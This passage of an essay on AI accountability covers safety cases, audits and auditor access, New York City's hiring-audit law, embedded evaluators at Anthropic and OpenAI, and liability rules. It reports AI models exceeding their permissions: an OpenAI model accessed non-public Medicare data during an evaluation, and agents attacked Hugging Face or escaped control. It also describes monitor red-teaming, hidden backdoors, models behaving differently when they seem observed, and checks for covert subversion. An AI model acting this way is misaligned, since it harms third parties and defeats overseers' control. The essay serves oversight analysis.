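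I think this is a reason to write the safety case anyway, provided that failing to complete it stops the run. If its writers cannot connect the evidence to the claim, the senior leaders have learned something they need to know before they decide. If a convincing case is only an aspiration, the run can go ahead with the gap still there. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but considers doing so far better than current practice. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

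The plan also depends on employees who are willing to write a harsh dissent about a colleague's project. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who is unsure what could lead to dismissal may write a milder dissent.

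Outside assessors have less to fear from a company's managers than its employees do. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards alongside its own safety cases. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, and another is that someone could detect it if a model reasoned about doing so.

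## Audits and the access they need

Suppose the refund shop tells its bank that at most 1 in 1,000 of the refunds its agent paid in September was wrong. The bank could ask an accounting firm to audit this. An audit is an examination of a claim against a stated criterion by someone independent of whoever made the claim, and it has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | In the shop's case |
|---|---|
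| A claim that could turn out to be false | At most 1 September refund in 1,000 was wrong |
| A criterion | The refund policy of 1 September 2026 |
| Evidence | Refunds that the accountants choose at random from the payment provider's statement |
| Independence | The accountants did not build or sell the agent, and earn the same fee whatever they find |

If the shop chose which refunds the accountants checked, they would learn only that it could find some correct ones. They would have nothing to check if the shop claimed only that its agent was "responsible".

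Checking a strict claim takes a lot of evidence. The shop paid about 1,670 refunds in September, so two wrong ones would make its claim false. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those two, the accountants would have to check about 1,300 refunds. If they found only one, they would have to check the remaining refunds too.

Companies use the word "audit" loosely, and three other exercises often go by the same name:

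| Exercise | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can this model do? | METR's estimate of the longest tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete |
| Certification | Does this product meet a published standard? | A laboratory's approval of a child's car seat |
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash |

Certification usually includes an audit, but the certifier also issues a pass-or-fail decision that buyers can use until the certificate expires. An investigation responds to a specific event, as the outside study of the Hugging Face attack did.

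Capability evaluations are the easiest to mistake for audits. An auditor checks someone else's claim, but OpenAI describes its outside evaluations as open-ended testing, in which each team uses its own methods to arrive at a claim about what a model can do. Evaluators may also have little freedom to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

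METR has also done work much closer to an audit. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. The criterion was the weakest of the four conditions here, because no published standard defines adequate support for such a claim and METR had to decide for itself what counted as adequate.

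### Auditors on the payroll

A company can also examine its own systems. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). It has five stages, which for a hiring tool might look like this:

| Stage | What the internal auditors do |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the tool is for and whom it could harm, such as older applicants |
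| Mapping | Find out who built each part, and interview them |
| Collecting documents | Gather the datasheets, model cards and design records, and note which are missing |
| Testing | Try to make the tool fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's stated principles, and recommend fixing, delaying or abandoning the tool |

Internal auditors can do all this before anyone has used the tool, when it is still easy to change. External auditors usually arrive after release and may not know which engineers to ask for. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing. Even a thorough internal audit therefore fails the fourth condition.

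Companies and regulators therefore give up access to gain independence when they use outside auditors instead of employees. How much the lack of access matters depends on what the outsiders need to see.

### What queries cannot show

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
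|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send queries and read the answers | Measure error rates, and look for failures she can think of |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as the probability of each word | See how close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | The parameters, and freedom to alter them | Calculate attacks, retrain the model and study its workings |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and staff | Find out why the model behaves as it does and what the company knew |

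Casper and colleagues argue that an audit that relies on queries alone is weak and sometimes misleading. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a small change to a 20-token prompt could make a model give instructions for a poison. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token, and with queries alone she has to try them almost blindly. With the parameters, she can estimate in a single pass through the network how each change would affect the probability of a harmful answer, then test only the few hundred most promising changes.

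She can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples of answering such questions. If it then gives accurate instructions that were not in the examples, it already had the knowledge and had only learned to refuse, so anyone who stole the model could get the instructions the same way.

Access to a model's parameters is not enough for a full audit. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the finished network. An auditor also can't tell from the parameters whether the company trained the model on the questions in its own tests, and needs the training data to check.

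Companies worry that wider access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't reveal the parameters, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, with legal penalties for disclosure. These measures protect the parameters quite well, but they do less to protect what auditors learn from talking to engineers.

Not every audit needs white-box access. The accountants in the shop's case need only the refunds, the requests and the policy. ProPublica found the racial disparity in COMPAS risk scores by comparing them with later arrests, without seeing inside the software. An auditor needs more access when a claim is about future behaviour or about what a company did during training. Frontier developers make many claims of both kinds.

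### New York City's hiring law

Hiring tools are well suited to compulsory audits because their outcomes are easy to count. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees considered for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

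The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The city requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. A small example shows why the combination matters. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
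| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Both | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The tool selects 30% of men and 30% of women, and 30% of each race, so the ratios of selection rates by sex and by race are all 1. But it selects Black women at half the rate of Black men, a ratio of 0.5. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

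The law does not set an acceptable ratio. An employer who posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though the figure could help an applicant who sues under other laws. The audit also does not cover age or disability, so it would not help an applicant who suspects that a tool rejected her because she is 58.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the 373 employers without an audit report had broken the law, because some use no such tool and others may think the law doesn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output decides the matter, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give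 the score less weight than that and post nothing. An outside investigator cannot distinguish that employer from one with no tool.

An employer's lawyers might well prefer this reading. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and rises to $1,500 for later ones, while a published ratio of 0.5 could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

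Most of this is due to the city letting the companies decide whether the law applied to them and then hardly checking. Better audits, such as ones with a stricter statistical test, would not have changed that.

### The White House Accord

Nobody has to interpret a city rule to know that OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models. On 29 September 2026, their executives and those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The National Law Review describes four layers of control in the one-page document:

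1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

In Raji and colleagues' terms, the second layer is internal audit, and the third supplies the independence that internal audit lacks. Banks and listed companies have similar arrangements. But the Accord's signatories did not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company sees the results. The Accord is voluntary, with no penalties or supervising agency, though its signatories suggested that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

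Because the Accord left the terms open, each company has negotiated its own. METR tried to set a common starting point in mid-October. It proposed that developers allow outside assessors to interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access and redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For assessing unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, including training code and the simulated environments where agents learn. Mother Jones quotes METR as calling this the ideal, so METR presumably expected less.

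### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun working there.

CNA reports that the six METR employees working at Anthropic have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR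 team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

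Anthropic's best-funded partner is Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

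On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, make payment depend on their findings, or have other significant business with them. Accenture seems to fail the last condition. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

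Anthropic's payments to Accenture may matter less than the money Accenture earns by helping businesses adopt AI, because a report that Claude was unsafe could make those clients reconsider. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors support it instead, and in August METR announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. A company can also withdraw access, and an organisation that studies frontier models may fear that more than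 losing a fee.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. The four organisations that signed agreements with the company on 16 November each have their own task:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test the systems that monitor for it |
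| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it has been offered, and can sample versions of the model from different points in training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October, according to Mother Jones.

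METR was already familiar with OpenAI's monitoring system. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could address those weaknesses, so even a narrow assessment can be useful.

Only the METR team at Anthropic has anything like an employee's access. The clearest contrast is with Apollo, whose team is the same size:

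| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four agreed claims |
| Withheld | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Staff | Encouraged to talk as they would to a colleague | Pre-approved staff, and others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
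| Publication | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, with limits on what staff have said |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo has the better-defined task. Each of its four claims could turn out to be false, which is a feature of an audit that a general search for risks lacks. Two of the claims are that strong tests do not lead models to subvert their developers' intentions, and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

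The rule about staff is the most restrictive. For example, if an engineer told Apollo over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in August, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable argument for this rule, since the engineer might be wrong and a court or regulator could later hold the company to a formal statement. But an assessor learns most from conversations about the things a company has most reason not to attest to.

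### Talking to staff

Critics of the agreements care more about access to staff than access to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. Auditors need people to tell them which documents matter.

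In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors as standards develop.

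OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes this harder to judge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Whatever the reason, an engineer deciding whether to approach Apollo knows that OpenAI will hear about it and that a colleague who worked closely with outside investigators has lost his job.

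Easy access to staff can make auditors less independent. Chiodo worries that auditors with a badge and a desk will start going to Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Apollo's four-month stay limits this risk, but it may be too short to learn how the company works. Rotating the members of a permanent team might be a better compromise.

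Insider access can distort the tests. Researchers at Transluce reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an assessor working from a company account should repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

### A finding without its evidence

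METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's pace of development shows how redactions affect a published finding. METR began this work before its embedded team arrived, under a separate arrangement. Over about 11 weeks, it analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

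METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind on this during the assessment and might have missed one. It warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks.

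The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than it considered ideal. Readers can't check how METR got from the data to "twice as fast", or see its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

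His second reason is serious for a company that has called for the whole industry to slow down, but it is also convenient, because it covers much of the material a competitor would pay for. An outsider can't tell how many of the deletions were made for each reason.

Still, Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. METR also compared the company's public risk report of August with a private version and other internal data, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this finding weeks before Anthropic's planned IPO and less than two months after Amodei's essay urging the industry to slow down. If Anthropic had had full control over the text, it would probably have removed the finding.

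Two steps would partly solve the problem of checking without disclosing anything about Anthropic's methods. A second organisation could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports the public version, so that readers would depend on two judgments instead of one. METR could also publish a hash of the full report, which would let anyone confirm years later that a newly released copy matched the original.

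### The companies' case for limits

Anthropic says it withholds information from the public mainly because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It withholds the architecture of its models even from METR's team because evaluators may also work for other companies. Team members are not allowed to share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

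These worries are reasonable, because an evaluator with privileged access to several frontier companies would be an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed no sensitive information was lost. But the limits on access also make some findings impossible. If an architectural change made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an assessor who couldn't see the architecture might notice the problem but never learn what caused it.

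According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. A company that negotiates its own audit will give most weight to protecting its secrets, since no one in the negotiations represents the people the model might harm.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an American bank cannot choose its federal examiners, negotiate what they may read or decline to have them back. National banks do pay for their examiners, because their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gets nearly all its income from fees on them. So a company can fund its own examination without much harm to the examiners' independence,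 provided it has no say over who they are or how much they earn. The pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants could work the same way.

### Audits by law

Illinois has gone further than the Accord by passing a law that requires audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, so these companies will no longer choose whether to have an auditor. New York City's experience suggests checking who decides whether a company is covered, what the auditor must measure, and what happens after a bad result. If the law stays vague about what to measure, developers could comply with an audit of their paperwork, which was Michael Power's complaint about British auditing.

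California's public register of AI auditors gives customers a place to check an auditor's name and the state a place to record complaints. It could also make it harder for a firm with a history of lenient reports to start again under a new name. But a register has no effect on a company that never hires an auditor, so a state that wants audits also needs officials who look for missing audits, as the Comptroller's staff did with those 32 companies.

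## Holding people and companies to account

An auditor may find that the refund agent paid the wrong customer, but finding the error doesn't return the money. Finally, Bryson claims that courts, regulators and others can make the humans behind a system answer for what it did.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that get in the way when people hand important decisions to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, revisited them for machine learning:

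| Barrier | How it works |
|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contributed that nobody seems responsible |
| Bugs | Developers shrug off errors as unavoidable |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine as if it were a moral actor |
| Ownership without liability | Companies own software and profit from it, but deny responsibility for the harm |

### One refund, four excuses

Suppose Maria Rossi returns a coffee machine and asks for her 180 euros. The shop's AI agent opens the order of another Maria Rossi, detects that the photograph doesn't match the product, and refers the request to an employee, who has 400 referrals waiting. The employee approves this one after 18 seconds, so the money goes to the wrong woman. Two companies besides the shop were involved. A developer trained the language model, and an integrator (a firm that builds products from other companies' models)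 connected it to the shop's order system.

The developer can say that the integrator let the model search for customers by name, and the integrator can say that the shop wouldn't pay for a login page. The shop can point to the employee's approval, and the employee can point to the 400 referrals. All of them may be telling the truth. A good audit trail would show what each one did, but Maria doesn't need anyone to divide the blame. She bought the machine from the shop, so the shop still owes her 180 euros, and it can try to recover the money from the integrator afterwards. The law often makes one party pay first when several contributed to a loss.

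Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible, because every learned component has some error rate and the shop itself accepted 1 wrong refund in 1,000. The shop can use that rate to decide how much to set aside for mistakes, but it doesn't oblige Maria to pay for one. This mistake was also avoidable, since ordinary code can match a customer number instead of a name.

Air Canada tried the third excuse in the chatbot case, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay.

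A person can also be the scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the employee's position a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2019, prosecutors decided that Uber, whose engineers had built in the one-second delay before braking, was not criminally liable for the Tempe crash. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

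The fourth barrier is a cap on liability, usually in the contract. If the integrator limits its liability to one year's fees of 5,000 euros, and a fault in its search tool causes 30,000 euros of wrong refunds, the shop has to pay the other 25,000.

Paying compensation also differs from giving an account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which is mainly about who must pay for harm, and that Nissenbaum was concerned with answerability. The shop could refund Maria from an insurance policy without asking why the agent opened the wrong order, and the next customer who shares a name with another would have the same trouble.

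### Liable unless proved careful

Bryson proposes making organisations liable for damage caused by software they develop unless they can prove due diligence. The proof would include their development records, down to the software libraries and hardware they used, and evidence of how they tested the product before release and monitored it afterwards. In her handbook chapter, she adds that the law could treat a failure to provide for accountability as negligence, and needless obscurity as a deliberate evasion of responsibility.

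Her rule falls between two that courts already use:

| Rule | What somebody must prove | Who bears the loss if the company was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim proves that the company was careless | The victim |
| Bryson's proposal | The company proves that it was careful | The victim |
| Strict product liability | The victim proves that a defect in the product harmed her | The company |

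Moving the burden of proof can change what a company does before anything goes wrong. Suppose proper testing costs 30,000 euros a year and would prevent accidents that cost victims 50,000. If victims have to prove carelessness and succeed 40% of the time, a company that skips the tests expects to pay 20,000 euros, so skipping them is cheaper. Under Bryson's rule, the same company has no tests to show the court and expects to pay the full 50,000, so testing saves it money.

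Under the proposal, someone harmed by a careful company gets nothing. Bryson doesn't seem entirely settled on this. Earlier in the same essay, she writes that the manufacturer or operator must be accountable for "any damage" a product causes, which sounds more like strict liability. Her rule also needs a standard of care that courts can apply. Engineers broadly agree on how to test a payment tool, but not on what counts as adequate care in training a frontier model.

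### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

A legal rule can do great harm if it puts the burden of proof on the wrong person. In England, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, argued in 1997 that it was impractical and that people usually notice computer errors.

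From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

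Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. At her 2010 trial she blamed the Horizon accounting system for a shortfall of about £74,000, and the Post Office resisted her lawyers' requests for more of the system's data. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

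The Post Office's conduct was also a cause. It knew of faults that it didn't disclose, and it often never requested the detailed audit records that Fujitsu held, let alone gave them to the defence. The presumption made this lack of disclosure more harmful because it required a sub-postmaster to produce evidence that the system had gone wrong, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

It also rests on a statistical mistake. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 144,000 sets of accounts a year. If the software reports a false shortfall in 1 set in 1,000, and theft causes a real one in another 1 in 1,000, there will be 144 of each. Half the people accused will be innocent, even though the software is right 99.9% of the time.

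In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Bev Littlewood proposed replacing the presumption with a two-stage rule. Anyone relying on a computer's records would first have to disclose its known errors and how the organisation dealt with them. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would then have to prove the records were reliable. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the law, and the presumption still applied when that exercise closed in April.

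### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, contains a presumption that works in the opposite direction. The directive imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a government is late, victims in that country may have to rely on the old rules, because a directive does not by itself bind private companies.

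Suppose software controlled the temperature of the kettle that leaked and burned a customer's hand. She can't examine the code, but if she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as temperature logs and test reports. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the kettle was defective. It can also presume that the kettle was defective, or that the defect caused her injury, if this is likely but the technology is so complex that she would have excessive difficulty proving it. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

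Although the English presumption helped send people to prison and the European one only determines who pays compensation, they can be compared by which side they disadvantage when evidence is missing, and they disadvantage opposite sides. The European approach seems clearly better where one side holds all the records, because only that side can do anything about a gap in them.

The directive won't help Maria Rossi, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not a purely financial loss such as a missing refund. The shop can't use it against the integrator either, because only individuals can claim. If a hiring tool rejected a job applicant because of her age, she would have to rely on discrimination law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make other kinds of claims over harm from AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

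### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records.

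A parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This is a serious weakness in any system of accountability, because overseers can't ask about an event they don't know about.

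The questioning may have had some effect. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during tests and had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Kwon said the company would support compulsory reporting.

By Bovens's definition, the hearing supplied a forum, an explanation and a judgement, which came when the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", but there was less evidence of consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty. It also says that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested whether the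 agent broke the law.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. They include considering compulsory reporting with deadlines, and options for making it a crime to fail to prevent certain harms. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no starting date. The prime minister also announced plans for a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, but Parliament would still have to turn those plans into law.

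### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under existing state laws over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

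A complaint is one side's account, and press reports of this one mix admitted facts with disputed ones:

| Statement | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it, and outside investigators documented it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI told it so, but these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
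| The attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | Allegation |
| OpenAI stonewalled the state's investigation | Allegation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance | A question for the court, which has not ruled |

OpenAI's spokesman told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That might be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a weak defence of the conduct and resembles the excuse about bugs. The company also told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, as reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).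 But Bonta says in the complaint that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open about them. His office says the company has left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 between them. ACS reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its data for such incidents. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a much larger sum. The other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. The state has also asked the court to order changes in how the company works and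 make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

This is roughly what Bryson wanted in 2018, when she wrote that local prosecutors should do most of the enforcement, alongside specialist regulators. California has not named any executives, although its complaint allows for 100 defendants to be identified later. Florida sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Those claims are also only allegations.

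### Does liability discourage records?

California's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's admissions. A company that never looked for such incidents would have none to admit, so a company's lawyers might reasonably ask whether it should look for them.

This objection is especially strong under strict liability. Suppose an agent causes 100,000 euros of harm, and the victim can prove her case 30% of the time if the company kept no logs and 90% of the time if it kept good ones. The company expects to pay 30,000 euros without logs and 90,000 with them. Logs that show how careful it was don't help, because care is no defence. Logs can also show that a product was not at fault, and engineers need them to fix it, but a company that expects to be at fault will often have a reason to keep fewer logs.

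Courts can remove this advantage by presuming that missing records would have counted against the company. If the company in the example lost every case in which it had no logs, it would expect to pay 100,000 euros without them, and keeping them would be cheaper. The European directive does this only in part. A court can order a company to disclose evidence "at its disposal", which probably doesn't include logs that it never made. But the directive also presumes a defect when a product breaks a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, and its preamble gives missing logging functions as an example. However, the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems used in hiring and credit don't start until December 2027, almost a year after the directive starts to apply.

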